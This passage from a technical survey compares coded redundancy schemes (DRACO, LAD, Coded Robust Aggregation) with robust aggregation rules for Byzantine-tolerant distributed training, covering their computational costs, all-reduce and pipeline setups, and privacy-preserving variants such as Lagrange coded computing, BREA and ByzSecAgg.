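The curves show the loss per round, but a round with $r=20$ requires 20 times as many gradients as one with $r=1$. Since each subset was a single example, raising $r$ from 1 to 20 is the same as raising each worker's batch from one example to 20. The baseline could have run 20 times as many rounds with the same computation.

Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied this trade-off for data from a single source. If the total number of gradients is fixed, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates. They found, in theory and in experiments, that the best batch size grows with the share of Byzantine workers. Some extra computation per round can therefore be worth having fewer updates under attack, but their workers do this by drawing larger batches, without a task matrix.

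Momentum might also achieve part of the effect without extra gradients. If every worker holds all the data and gets a random subset in each round, the differences between subsets become noise that varies from round to round, which worker momentum reduces. LAD with $r=1$ and momentum would therefore be a natural baseline, but Li and colleagues didn't include it. They do object to methods that rely on a worker's history, because a worker that is honest now may have been Byzantine earlier. That objection applies only if the set of Byzantine workers changes.

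### Coded Robust Aggregation

Copying the whole data set to every worker can be impractical. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, describes a method that requires less storage. Each worker receives part of the data before training and keeps that part throughout. If 100 workers hold an average of four copies of each of 1,000 subsets, each worker stores an average of 40 subsets, or 4% of the data.

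The way data is assigned to workers comes from a method for handling slow workers. In *Stochastic Gradient Coding for Straggler Mitigation in Distributed Learning*, Bitar, Wootters and El Rouayheb (2019) spread a few copies of each example evenly over the workers and let the server ignore any that were late. Other workers usually held the missing examples, so the sum stayed approximately correct. Coded Robust Aggregation uses a similar balanced assignment, in which every pair of workers shares the same number of data subsets. Each worker divides each subset's gradient by the number of workers that hold that subset, adds up the results and sends the sum. The server then combines these sums with a robust rule, whereas Bitar and colleagues add them.

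Exact balance is often impossible. For example, two workers with 40 of 1,000 subsets each would have to share 1.6 subsets. The experiments therefore assigned subsets at random, as Bitar and colleagues had done. If each worker draws its 40 subsets independently, on average about 17 subsets will not be assigned to any worker.

The convergence guarantee says little about such low redundancy. It limits the largest distance between any two honest messages and doesn't take into account that random deviations partly cancel in an average. When the subsets have similar numbers of copies, the error floor, measured per subset, is about

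$$\frac{c\,\beta^2\,(1-r/n)}{1-2c\,(1-r/n)},$$

where $\beta^2$ now limits every subset's squared deviation and $c$ is smaller for more robust rules. The formula applies only while the denominator is positive. For the trimmed mean with 20% Byzantine workers, $c$ is about 1.33, so 100 workers would need at least 63 copies of each gradient. DRACO needs 41 and makes no error. In practice, random assignment should help much sooner, since going from one copy to four cuts the expected squared deviation of a worker's average to about a quarter.

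The proof also assumes that a new random set of workers is Byzantine in each round, which the paper calls the strongest form of attack because the server can't learn who is Byzantine. However, a fixed set may do more harm to this method, because the subsets those workers hold count too little throughout training, and a subset held only by them never counts. LAD avoids this bias by reassigning the tasks in every round, so its workers need access to all the data.

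On linear regression with 20% Byzantine workers and four copies of the data, the method learned faster than four robust rules without redundancy. It also outperformed a server that was given the identities of the honest workers and averaged only their gradients, because that server lost the data assigned to the Byzantine workers. With 10% Byzantine workers, four copies gave nearly the same result as training without an attack, whereas the exact scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues would need 11. But all the examples in that comparison came from one source, so an error floor from heterogeneity would hardly have shown.

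The researchers also trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 100 workers, 20% of which were Byzantine and reversed the signs of their messages. Each of 100 subsets contained a single digit, and the server used the coordinate-wise median. With one subset per worker, the median did worse than plain averaging. With ten random subsets per worker, which cover between six and seven different digits on average, Coded Robust Aggregation did best. It also had the highest accuracy when the digits were mixed evenly. However, workers computed only a tenth as many gradients per round in the runs that used the median without redundancy, and the tests again included no attack designed to stay within the spread of honest gradients.

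### Compressing the averages

LAD's messages have as many entries as a full gradient, which can be a burden on a slow network. In the compressed version, Com-LAD, each worker averages its $r$ gradients and compresses the result. The compression is random but correct on average, and its expected squared error is at most $\delta$ times the squared norm of the vector. One such method, random sparsification, keeps a random selection of entries, scales them up and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps 30 of 100 entries, it multiplies them by 100/30, and $\delta$ is about 2.3.

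Compression makes honest messages differ again because each worker keeps different entries. These differences are smaller if each worker averages the gradients of its subsets before compressing. Near the best model, the gradients of single subsets can still be large, but they point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. The average is therefore smaller, and so is its compression error.

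The theorem for Com-LAD leaves an error floor even at $r=n$, which seems too pessimistic when the compression is mild. At $r=n$ every honest worker compresses the same vector $\bar g$, so the compression error shrinks along with the true gradient. If $\kappa\delta$ is small enough, the server can approach a point where the gradient is zero. Strong compression can make $\kappa\delta$ too large for this.

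Li and colleagues tested Com-LAD on the regression problem with 30 Byzantine workers, $r=3$ and 30 of 100 entries kept. Com-LAD did better than the same robust rules used without redundancy. A competing method that screens messages by their length did slightly better than Com-LAD with the trimmed mean alone, but worse than Com-LAD with mixing.

The trimmed mean is poorly suited to sparsified messages because about 70 of the 100 values for each parameter are zero. If the server dropped the 30 highest and the 30 lowest, as 30 Byzantine workers require, almost all the remaining values would be zero and the model would barely change. The trimming parameter was again 0.1, which let some non-zero values through. Mixing probably helps so much here because it averages 70 messages at a time, which fills in the zeros before trimming. Li and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, although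 at $r=3$ each worker computes three times as many gradients.

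## What does each family cost as the number of workers grows?

Coded redundancy adds computation for the workers, while robust aggregation adds it for the server. Which adds less overhead depends on how fast the number of Byzantine workers grows with the cluster, and on whether computing, sending or combining gradients takes up most of each training round.

In the table, a gradient has $d$ entries, and a share is $1/n$ of the mini-batch or, in the last column, of the training data. The third column leaves out constants and logarithms.

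| Method | Shares each worker computes | Server's work per round | Entries each worker sends | Shares of data each worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $1$ | $nd$ | $d$ | $1$ |
| Exact code (DRACO) | $2f+1$ | $nd$ | $d$ | $2f+1$ |
| Detection, with rechecking | $f+1$, at most $2f+1$ | $nd$ | $d$, more after a disagreement | up to $2f+1$ |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | $1$ | $nd$ | $d$ | $1$ |
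| Geometric median | $1$ | $nd$ per pass | $d$ | $1$ |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan | $1$ | $n^2d$ | $d$ | $1$ |
| DETOX with $k$ buckets | $r$ | $nd + k^2d$ | $d$ | $r$ |
| ByzShield with Latin squares | $r$ | $n^2d/r$ | $nd/r$ | $r$ |
| LAD | $r$ | same as its robust rule | $d$ | $n$ |

Aggregation methods also differ in how much memory the server needs. The server keeps only a running sum for averaging and one candidate per group for a majority vote, but it needs all $n$ values of a coordinate at once to compute a median. For 100 workers and a billion parameters in 32-bit precision, the gradients take up 400 GB, so the server may have to process them in pieces.

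### When the Byzantine share stays fixed

If $f$ stays at five as workers join, DRACO's eleven copies become a smaller part of the total work, but if $f$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the number of copies grows with the cluster. In the next table, 10% of the workers are Byzantine.

| Workers | Copies for exact correction | Part of the batch each worker computes | Pairs of gradients Krum compares |
|---|---|---|---|
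| 50 | 11 | 22% | 1,225 |
| 500 | 101 | 20.2% | 124,750 |
| 5,000 | 1,001 | 20.02% | 12,497,500 |

In all three clusters, each worker computes about a fifth of the batch, so training runs at most about five times as fast as on one machine. Detection with $f+1$ copies raises this limit to about ten times. If the operator enlarges the batch in proportion to $n$, each worker's load grows at the same rate.

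Distance-based rules don't increase the workers' load, but ten times as many workers give the server a hundred times as many pairs to compare. Rajput and colleagues designed DETOX to avoid growth in both the workers' load and the server's comparisons. If a worker takes time $T$ to compute its own share, a round with Krum takes on the order of $T + n^2d$. A round with DETOX takes $T\log f + nd$, because voting needs only about $\log f$ copies when few workers are Byzantine, and the server applies the robust rule to only a few averages. DETOX is therefore faster when the server is the bottleneck, but not when $T$ is much larger than $n^2d$.

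### DRACO's timings

Chen and colleagues timed each part of a round while training the image network ResNet-152 on 45 workers, five of which sent a large constant vector. The times are in seconds.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding | Combining at the server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 68.2 |
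| Cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 75.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 0 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

Compared with plain averaging, workers using the repetition code spent about twelve times as long computing gradients, roughly what eleven copies would suggest, but the whole round took only 2.3 times as long. The geometric median added almost nothing to the workers' computation but took by far the longest overall, because the server spent 212 seconds finding the median.

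These figures date from 2018, and the setup favoured the code. The machines had only CPUs, and each worker processed four small images per round. Computing gradients therefore took 6% of an unprotected round, and nearly all the rest went on sending 45 gradients to one server. Multiplying such a small amount of computing time by twelve doesn't add much. In another test, with 15 workers, Chen and colleagues raised $f$ from one to seven, where every worker computes the whole batch. The time to reach 70% accuracy hardly rose, because communication still took most of the time.

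The geometric median was also very slow. It took more than 2,000 times as long to compute as averaging, although *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) puts its computational complexity at nearly linear, the same order as averaging. Stopping the search early saves time, but Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues found in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) that limiting the number of iterations in rules of this kind can significantly worsen the final model.

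With a large enough batch, the repetition code would become slower than the geometric median. If gradient computation time grows in proportion to the number of images and nothing else changes, the two take equally long at about 43 images per worker. At 400 images per worker, a round would take about 190 seconds with averaging, 420 with the same slow geometric median and 2,130 with the repetition code.

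### Later measurements

On GPUs, a median can take little more time than an average. *Garfield* (2020) timed several rules on gradients with ten million entries that were already in GPU memory. Averaging took about 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 workers, and the coordinate-wise median stayed close to it as the number of workers grew. Multi-Krum and Bulyan slowed down with the square of the number of workers, as expected from the formulas. The fast median needed special code because GPU threads run in groups that execute the same instruction, while standard selection algorithms take different branches for different coordinates. Garfield's version builds the median from a step that sorts three values without branching.

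Redundancy can also save time overall if it reduces the load on a slow server. On 45 workers without GPUs, Rajput and colleagues found that rounds ran up to three times as fast using DETOX with groups of three as they did using the robust rule alone. Unexpectedly, communication also took less time. The workers had more to compute and finished at more varied times, so fewer were sending gradients at once.

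The number of gradients each worker sends can greatly affect training time. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained the same network on 25 workers, three of them Byzantine, in 3.14 hours with the plain median, 4 hours with DETOX and 10.81 hours with ByzShield. Both DETOX and ByzShield computed every gradient five times, but each ByzShield worker sent five gradients per round, while each DETOX worker sent only one.

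For distance-based rules, recent work attacks the $n^2d$ term directly. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, start from the fact that rules such as Krum and the geometric median use only the distances between gradients. The server multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it to $k$ numbers and roughly preserves all distances. It runs the robust rule on the short vectors to get a weight for each worker, and then takes the weighted average of the full gradients. To keep squared lengths within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough that

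$$k \ge \frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\Bigl(n + 2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Bigr).$$

For 100 workers, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $k$ is about 8,000, even for a model with a billion parameters. The bound on the Byzantine part of the error grows by a factor of $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, which is 3 here. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the factor is only 1.22, but $k$ rises to about 200,000.

Zuo and colleagues put the server's total work at order $nd$ and report speedups of orders of magnitude on image data sets. That requires a projection matrix that is almost all zeros. With 8,000 rows and no zeros, the projection alone would take far more work than computing the 4,950 distances it replaces. Very sparse matrices preserve distances less reliably when a few parameters dominate a gradient, which an attacker could arrange. The method also doesn't help coordinate-wise rules, because the projection mixes the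 coordinates. Workers still have to send full gradients.

### When gradients take most of the time

Training a large model involves far more computation per message than DRACO's experiment did. As a rule of thumb, computing a gradient for a dense language model takes six operations per parameter per token, so a worker that processes 100,000 tokens in a round performs about 600,000 operations per parameter. Comparing all pairs of gradients from 100 workers takes about three operations per parameter for each pair, or about 15,000 per parameter in total. A single server could make these comparisons in a small fraction of the time the workers need to compute their gradients.

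To protect the same cluster against ten Byzantine workers, DRACO would need 21 copies of each gradient, which adds 12 million operations per parameter to every worker's load. As gradients take longer to compute, the overhead of a code approaches a factor of $r$, the number of copies, however fast the decoder is, and even $r=2$ doubles the gradient computation.

Distance-based rules again need a lot of computation in very large clusters. With 1,000 workers, comparing every pair of gradients takes about 1.5 million operations per parameter, more than twice each worker's own load. But a squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so many machines can share this work, whereas every worker is already busy computing the extra gradients that a code requires.

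Random checks avoid most of the factor $r$, requiring about 1.5 copies in the example from Gupta and Vaidya's scheme, but they let some false steps through. Gorbunov and colleagues combine these checks with a robust aggregation rule that limits the damage until a check identifies the Byzantine worker.

### Clusters that add gradients in the network

Most distributed training systems no longer send everything to one server, according to Gorbunov and colleagues. They use all-reduce procedures, in which the workers compute the average among themselves. In the butterfly version, each worker handles one $n$th of the coordinates. It receives that part of every gradient, averages it and sends the result to all the workers. Each worker transfers a fixed multiple of $d$ numbers regardless of cluster size, whereas a server receives $nd$. Other versions pass partial sums from worker to worker, so no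 machine receives all the individual gradients.

An average can be computed from partial sums, but a median can't be computed from the medians of groups. The groups (1, 2, 9), (1, 2, 9) and (7, 8, 9) have medians 2, 2 and 8, and the median of those is 2, but the median of all nine values is 7. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) lists this as one of three obstacles to running robust rules without a coordinator. Another is that the rules are discontinuous, so a tiny difference between two machines' inputs can make Krum select a different gradient on each. The third is that a Byzantine worker can send different vectors to different machines, which then have to agree on which workers to exclude.

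Butterfly all-reduce suits coordinate-wise rules better, because the worker in charge of a coordinate receives all $n$ values and can take their median. But that worker may itself be Byzantine. Gorbunov and colleagues developed a protocol for this case:

1. Each worker broadcasts a hash, a short fingerprint, of every part of its gradient. It then can't send a different version later without exposing itself.
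2. The worker in charge of a part applies centred clipping to the $n$ versions it receives, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
3. The workers jointly draw a random direction. If the clipping is correct, the clipped differences between the gradients and the result add up to zero. Each worker broadcasts the inner product of its own difference with the random direction, and everyone checks that the sum is zero.
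4. A few randomly chosen workers recompute other workers' gradients instead of computing their own. If one of them accuses another worker, all the others repeat the computation and ban whichever of the two was wrong.

Each worker transfers on the order of $d + n^2$ data. For 1,000 workers and a billion parameters, $n^2$ is only a thousandth of $d$. The protocol requires every worker to have all the data, and comparing hashes works only if honest machines reproduce each other's gradients bit for bit.

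Gorbunov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. With strong clipping and two workers checking in each round, which took an eighth of the total computation, the model quickly recovered from every attack tested. One checker was enough for all the attacks except *A Little Is Enough*. The workers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps. In a larger test, they trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 machines. Without attackers, the protocol raised the final loss by at most 1.3%.

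A repetition code could also work with all-reduce if the members of each group compared hashes of their gradients and one member then added the agreed gradient to the sum. This would catch many hardware faults, but if that member were malicious, it could still add a different gradient.

### Models split across machines

Many models are too large for one GPU. In fully sharded training, as *Chopper* (2025) describes it, each GPU stores only part of the weights, gradients and optimiser state. The GPUs assemble a layer's full weights when they need them and delete them afterwards. After the GPUs compute the gradients, a reduce-scatter step adds them up and leaves each GPU with the sum for its own part.

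In principle, a coordinate-wise median could replace this sum. Each GPU would receive $n$ versions of its part, about as much data as reduce-scatter already moves, but it would have to keep all $n$ in memory instead of one running total. The GPUs could limit this memory use by processing one layer at a time.

Pipeline parallelism is harder to protect. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its outputs, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. During the backward pass, gradients with respect to the activations travel in the opposite direction. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that robust rules for parameter gradients don't cover these messages. If a Byzantine machine sends false activations, honest machines further along compute wrong gradients from them.

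An operator could treat each complete pipeline as one worker, but a single Byzantine machine would spoil the whole pipeline. If a random 5% of machines are Byzantine, about 56% of pipelines with 16 machines contain at least one, so a robust rule no longer has an honest majority of pipelines. Duplicating each stage and comparing the results would work, but it would use half the machines only for verification.

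Dolatabadi and colleagues instead place trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals at its stage and flags workers whose signals are unusually far from it. Workers are normally banned only after repeated violations, so one odd batch does not exclude an honest worker. In tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on 128 workers, a quarter of each stage's workers were malicious. When they sent zeros as activations, the final loss rose from 3.82 to 11.76 without verification but was 3.81 with it.

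The check is statistical, so it misses some attacks. It caught none of the workers that reversed or randomly flipped the signs of the gradients passed between stages, and the final loss in those cases was between 3.89 and 3.99. The method also assumes honest workers in the first and last layers and during an initial warm-up period. In a test with a four-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, the loss was 3.71 under attack and 3.67 without an attack. The verifiers don't protect the step that combines parameter gradients, but they can be combined with a robust aggregation rule. Replacing all-reduce with Krum or Bulyan made little difference to convergence.

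### Compressed messages and slow workers

Compression works better with robust aggregation than with most codes. Compression error adds variation among honest gradients, which makes a robust rule less accurate but doesn't stop it from working. Averaging several gradients before compression, as in Li and colleagues' Com-LAD method, limits this effect. A majority vote still works if all members of a group compress identically, for example by using the same random seed. DRACO's cyclic code is more fragile because compressed honest answers no longer satisfy the relation used to detect false ones.

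Decoding can also enlarge the compression error. In the three-worker code of Tandon and colleagues, the server can recover the sum as $z_1+z_3$ or as $2z_1-z_2$. If each message has an independent error with variance $v$, the error in the sum has variance $2v$ in the first case and $5v$ in the second. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026), which deals with slow workers rather than Byzantine ones, combines compression with a binary code. The server decodes by adding messages, so no weight magnifies an error.

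A repetition code needs one extra copy for each slow worker it tolerates and two for each Byzantine worker. Tolerating $f$ false and $s$ late answers therefore takes $2f+s+1$ copies, or 14 for five Byzantine and three slow workers. For slow workers alone, *Pipelined Gradient Coding* (2026) describes a method that needs no more computation than uncoded training.

With robust aggregation, the server can go ahead without the late answers, but it then tolerates fewer Byzantine workers. If it can't tell a slow worker from a Byzantine one that stays silent, it can safely wait for only $n-f$ answers, as Garfield does in its asynchronous mode. Up to $f$ of those may still be false, so a median needs $n > 3f$ instead of $n > 2f$. With 25 workers, it tolerates eight Byzantine workers instead of twelve. The server also loses the late workers' data, so if the same workers are late in every round, the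 model never learns from any unusual examples they hold. With coded redundancy, other workers have copies of those examples.

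## Can either family work when the training data must stay private?

Both families conflict with privacy. In coded redundancy, several workers compute on the same examples, so more parties see the raw data. To tolerate $f$ Byzantine workers, the scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues copies each example to at least $f+1$ workers, and DRACO copies it to $2f+1$. With $f=5$, at least six machines would see each example, such as a patient's record, and up to five of them might be hostile.

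Robust aggregation leaves the data with their owners, but the server has to compare individual gradients. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) points out that privacy protocols for federated learning hide these gradients from the server.

### What a gradient can reveal

Suppose a linear model predicts $w \cdot x + b$, and a worker computes the gradient of half the squared error on one example. If the prediction is off by $e$, the gradient is $e\,x$ for the weights and $e$ for $b$. For a patient aged 62 with a blood pressure of 140 and an error of 0.5, the worker sends 31, 70 and 0.5. Anyone who sees these numbers can divide the first two by the third and recover the patient's data.

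Averaging gradients over a batch mixes the examples and makes them harder to reconstruct, but it isn't a reliable protection. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites several attacks in which a curious server or worker reconstructs training examples from gradients in certain scenarios. It also cites attacks on the finished model, including some that infer whether a particular record was in the training data.

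### Computing on data the workers can't read

Yu, Li and colleagues (2018) showed in *Lagrange Coded Computing* how to use coded redundancy without revealing the data to the workers. The server holds the data, and the task is to apply a polynomial function $h$ to each of $k$ blocks.

1. The server draws $t$ random blocks and finds the polynomial $u$ of degree at most $k+t-1$ that passes through the data blocks at the points 1 to $k$ and through the random blocks at the next $t$ points.
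2. It gives each worker the value of $u$ at a different point, avoiding the points 1 to $k$.
3. Each worker applies $h$ to its value as if it were ordinary data.
4. The honest answers lie on the polynomial $h(u(z))$. The server decodes this polynomial, correcting false answers, and reads off the results at the points 1 to $k$.

For example, suppose the server wants the squares of 2 and 3 from eight workers. It works modulo 11, keeping only remainders after division by 11, and draws the random number 7. The polynomial $u(z) = 7z^2+2z+4$ takes the values 2, 3 and 7 at the points 1, 2 and 3. The workers each get one of its values at the points 3 to 10, which are 7, 3, 2, 4, 9, 6, 6 and 9. Their squares are 5, 9, 4, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 4. These lie on a polynomial of degree 4, whose values at 1 and 2 are 4 and 9, the squares the server wanted.

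If one answer is late and one of the other seven is false, the server can still find the right polynomial. Any polynomial of degree 4 that fits six of the seven answers must fit at least five honest ones, and five points determine it. A single worker learns nothing about the data, because the random number makes every possible value of its share equally likely. Two workers who compared their shares could learn something, because the server used only one random number.

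In general, if $h$ has degree $p$, the scheme tolerates $f$ Byzantine and $s$ slow workers and hides the data from any $t$ colluding workers as long as

$$p\,(k+t-1) + s + 2f + 1 \;\le\; n.$$

The polynomial $h(u(z))$ has degree at most $p(k+t-1)$, so the server needs $p(k+t-1)+1$ values to determine it. As with plain copies, each slow worker adds one to this requirement and each Byzantine worker adds two. In the example, the total is $2 \times 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8$.

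The advantage over plain copies grows with the number of blocks. For ten blocks, a function of degree 2 and five Byzantine workers who may also pool what they see, the condition requires 39 workers that each process one block. Plain copies would take 110 such computations and would not keep the data private. As with the codes for linear models, the saving comes from encoding the data instead of the gradients. Yu and colleagues proved that when the data must stay private, no scheme with a linear encoding needs fewer workers for functions that are linear in each of their inputs.

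The method suits linear regression, whose gradient has degree 2 in the data. On 40 workers in Amazon's cloud, Yu and colleagues ran it 6.8 to 13.4 times as fast as uncoded training. But these runs tested it only against slow workers and used no random blocks, so they don't show how adding privacy or protection against Byzantine workers affects speed. The server also sees all the data, so the method doesn't help hospitals that don't trust the server with their records.

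### Neural networks and approximate codes

Neural networks generally don't compute polynomials. A designer could replace each activation function with a polynomial, but the degrees multiply from layer to layer. If ten layers each square their inputs, the output has degree 1,024, and hiding even one block from one curious worker would require more than a thousand workers. For simpler models, a low-degree polynomial can approximate the loss, and the server recovers the exact gradient of that approximation.

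Another approach keeps the original function and accepts approximate decoding. Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, replace the polynomial $u$ with a ratio of polynomials. If block $X_i$ belongs to the point $\alpha_i$, its weight at the point $z$ is proportional to

$$\frac{(-1)^i}{z-\alpha_i}.$$

The workers can apply almost any reasonably smooth function to their shares. The server draws a curve of the same kind through their answers and uses it to estimate the results. These estimates generally become more accurate as more answers arrive.

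This code works with real numbers, and no random real number can make every share equally likely. The data owner adds Gaussian noise instead, so colluding workers still learn something about the data. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues bound how much they learn by treating them as antennas that receive a noisy signal. More noise hides the data better but makes the curve harder to reconstruct.

Approximation also makes Byzantine workers harder to find, because honest results no longer match exactly. For networks in which participants exchange encoded data without a trusted aggregator, Martínez-Luaña and colleagues compare decoded results approximately and identify Byzantine workers by group testing, which checks several workers at once. For federated learning, they combine the code with existing robust rules. They report less leakage and better resilience in tests against actual privacy attacks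 and malicious workers. An attacker might still go unnoticed if it keeps its errors within the comparison's tolerance.

### Running a robust rule on hidden gradients

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the workers' gradients and nothing else. Each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number, which one worker adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own. If three workers have the gradients 1, 2 and 3 and the pairs' secrets are 50, −20 and 70, the workers might send 31, 22 and −47. The secrets cancel in the sum, which is 6. But if one message is false, the server can't tell which one to reject.

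BREA, a protocol by So, Güler and Avestimehr, lets the server run Multi-Krum without seeing any individual gradient. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined.

1. Each worker converts its gradient to whole numbers modulo a large prime. It rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average.
2. It chooses a random polynomial of degree $t$ whose value at zero is its gradient, and sends every other worker the value at a different point. Any $t$ workers together learn nothing about the gradient.
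3. It also broadcasts commitments, values that fix the polynomial without revealing it, so that the others can check their shares.
4. For every pair of gradients, each worker computes the squared distance between the two shares it holds and sends this number to the server.
5. The server decodes the true squared distances, runs Multi-Krum and announces which $m$ workers it has selected.
6. Each worker adds up its shares of the selected gradients, and the server decodes their sum.

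Suppose $t=1$ and two workers with gradients 4 and 1 choose the polynomials $4+5z$ and $1+3z$. At the points 1, 2 and 3, their shares are 9 and 4, 14 and 7, and 19 and 10. The squared distances between the two shares at each point are 25, 49 and 81. The polynomial of degree 2 through these values equals 9 at zero, which is the squared distance between 4 and 1. If the server selects both workers, the shares sum to 13, 21 and 29, which lie on a line that equals 5 at zero, the sum of the gradients. With two more answers for each Byzantine worker, the server can also correct false reports.

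The protocol works if

$$n \;\ge\; 2f + 1 + \max\{\,m+2,\; s+2t\,\},$$

where $s$ is the number of workers that may drop out. In their main test, So and colleagues used 40 workers, which is exactly the minimum for 12 Byzantine workers, seven colluding ones and 13 selected gradients. On evenly divided MNIST data, BREA was about as accurate as ordinary federated averaging without attackers. However, the Byzantine workers sent uniformly random vectors, which are easy to detect. The convergence proof also assumes that all workers draw their data from the same source.

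The server still learns the distance between every pair of gradients, and these distances show which participants have similar data. If it also knows some of the gradients, it can work out every other gradient's components along the directions in which the known ones differ. BREA's guarantees don't cover a server that colludes with workers. A curious server could also select just one worker and decode its gradient as the "sum", so honest workers should refuse to answer if the selected group is too small.

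### Cutting the cost of secret sharing

In BREA, each worker sends every other worker a share as long as its whole gradient. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) cuts the gradient into $K$ pieces and uses them as coefficients of a single polynomial, so each share is $1/K$ as long.

The difficulty is that the distances are no longer easy to read off. ByzSecAgg therefore has each worker share its pieces again in reverse order. If two gradients differ by (3, 4), the difference between their polynomials is $3+4x$ in the original order and $4+3x$ in reverse. The product is

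$$(3+4x)(4+3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x^2,$$

and the middle coefficient, 25, is the squared distance $3^2+4^2$. The random terms that hide the gradients have higher powers of $x$ and don't affect this coefficient. The other coefficients would reveal more about the gradients, so the workers add random numbers to all of them except the middle one. The server then decodes the distances, runs Multi-Krum and recovers the sum of the selected gradients, as in BREA.

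The commitments no longer grow with the length of the gradient, and the workers use them to check that no worker changed its gradient between the two rounds of sharing. The commitments depend on a secret number that a trusted authority must generate. Using more pieces makes the shares shorter but reduces the number of faults the scheme can tolerate, because the number of pieces, $K$, can be at most $(n-s+1)/2 - f - t$.

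The table gives values from the formulas of Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues for 100 workers and a million parameters, with ten Byzantine and ten colluding workers, no dropouts and $K=30$. The first row is for robust aggregation without privacy.

| Protocol | Numbers each worker sends | Numbers the server receives | Total size of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1 million | 100 million | none |
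| BREA | 100 million | 31 million | 1 billion |
| ByzSecAgg | 6.7 million | 2.5 million | 12,800 |

The server receives less than it would without privacy because it never collects the individual gradients. Each worker does more work because it computes all 4,950 distances on its shares. The server still learns the distances, but the privacy definition covers collusion between the server and up to $t$ workers.

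With two servers, workers don't need to send shares to one another. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020), each worker splits its gradient into two shares and sends one to each server. One server learns only the distances between gradients, which it can use to run any distance-based rule, and the other learns nothing. The gradients stay private only if the servers don't pool their shares.

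Rules that sort values, such as the median, are harder to run on hidden gradients because comparisons on secret shares take far more computation than polynomials such as sums and squared distances. Multi-Krum avoids comparisons on the shares but performs poorly on heterogeneous data. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) therefore adds nearest-neighbour mixing. The server again decodes distances, and the workers prepare the mixed gradients from secret shares. Checking the shares requires $n > 3f$, and each worker's communication grows with $n^2d$ instead of $nd$.

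### How added noise weakens a robust rule

Secret sharing hides the individual gradients but not the sum or the finished model, which can also leak data. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the sum or the model. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small amount $\delta$. A stricter version, user-level privacy, protects everything one worker holds. Workers or the server typically clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$ and add Gaussian noise.

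If the workers don't trust the server, they must add the noise themselves, which spreads the honest workers' gradients further apart. Suppose 90 honest workers clip their gradients to length 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the million coordinates. Each noise vector has a length of about 100. The plain average of the 90 noisy gradients would differ from the noiseless average by only about 10.5, but a robust rule with $\kappa=0.3$ could return a vector up to about 55 away from the plain average.

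Momentum doesn't remove this error, because workers that train for more rounds reveal more about their data and must add more noise in each round to keep the same $\varepsilon$.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes a small simulation with 20 participants, five of them Byzantine, and a task that imitated fraud detection and clinical risk prediction. With both noise and a trimmed mean, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the rare class was about four times that of plain averaging. The trimmed mean did better still without noise, and its advantage over averaging narrowed as the noise increased.

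### The joint cost of privacy and robustness

In the trilemma paper, Allouah and colleagues worked out the least possible error for workers that protect each of their $N$ examples from a curious server. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess loss is at least

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 nN^2} \;+\; \frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2N^2} \;+\; \frac fn\,G^2 .$$

The terms are the error from privacy alone, the extra error from combining privacy with robustness, and the error from robustness alone. The second term is $f/d$ times the first, so with ten Byzantine workers and a million parameters it is negligible. The proof of the lower bound requires strict privacy, with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.006 for 100 workers with 10,000 examples each. Allouah and colleagues note that a somewhat weaker bound would hold without this condition.

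They also proved that an algorithm can match the bound up to a logarithmic factor for strongly convex losses, but only with a suitable robust rule. With a median, the extra error could be $d$ times as large, because $\kappa$ compares a rule's error with the total variance over all coordinates, which for pure noise grows with $d$. But 90 noise vectors in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so their spread in any single direction is only about a ninetieth of the total. Their rule, SMEA, uses this by examining every set of $n-f$ gradients and averaging the one whose largest spread in any direction is smallest. For ten Byzantine workers among 100, there are about 17 trillion such sets, so the rule is impractical.

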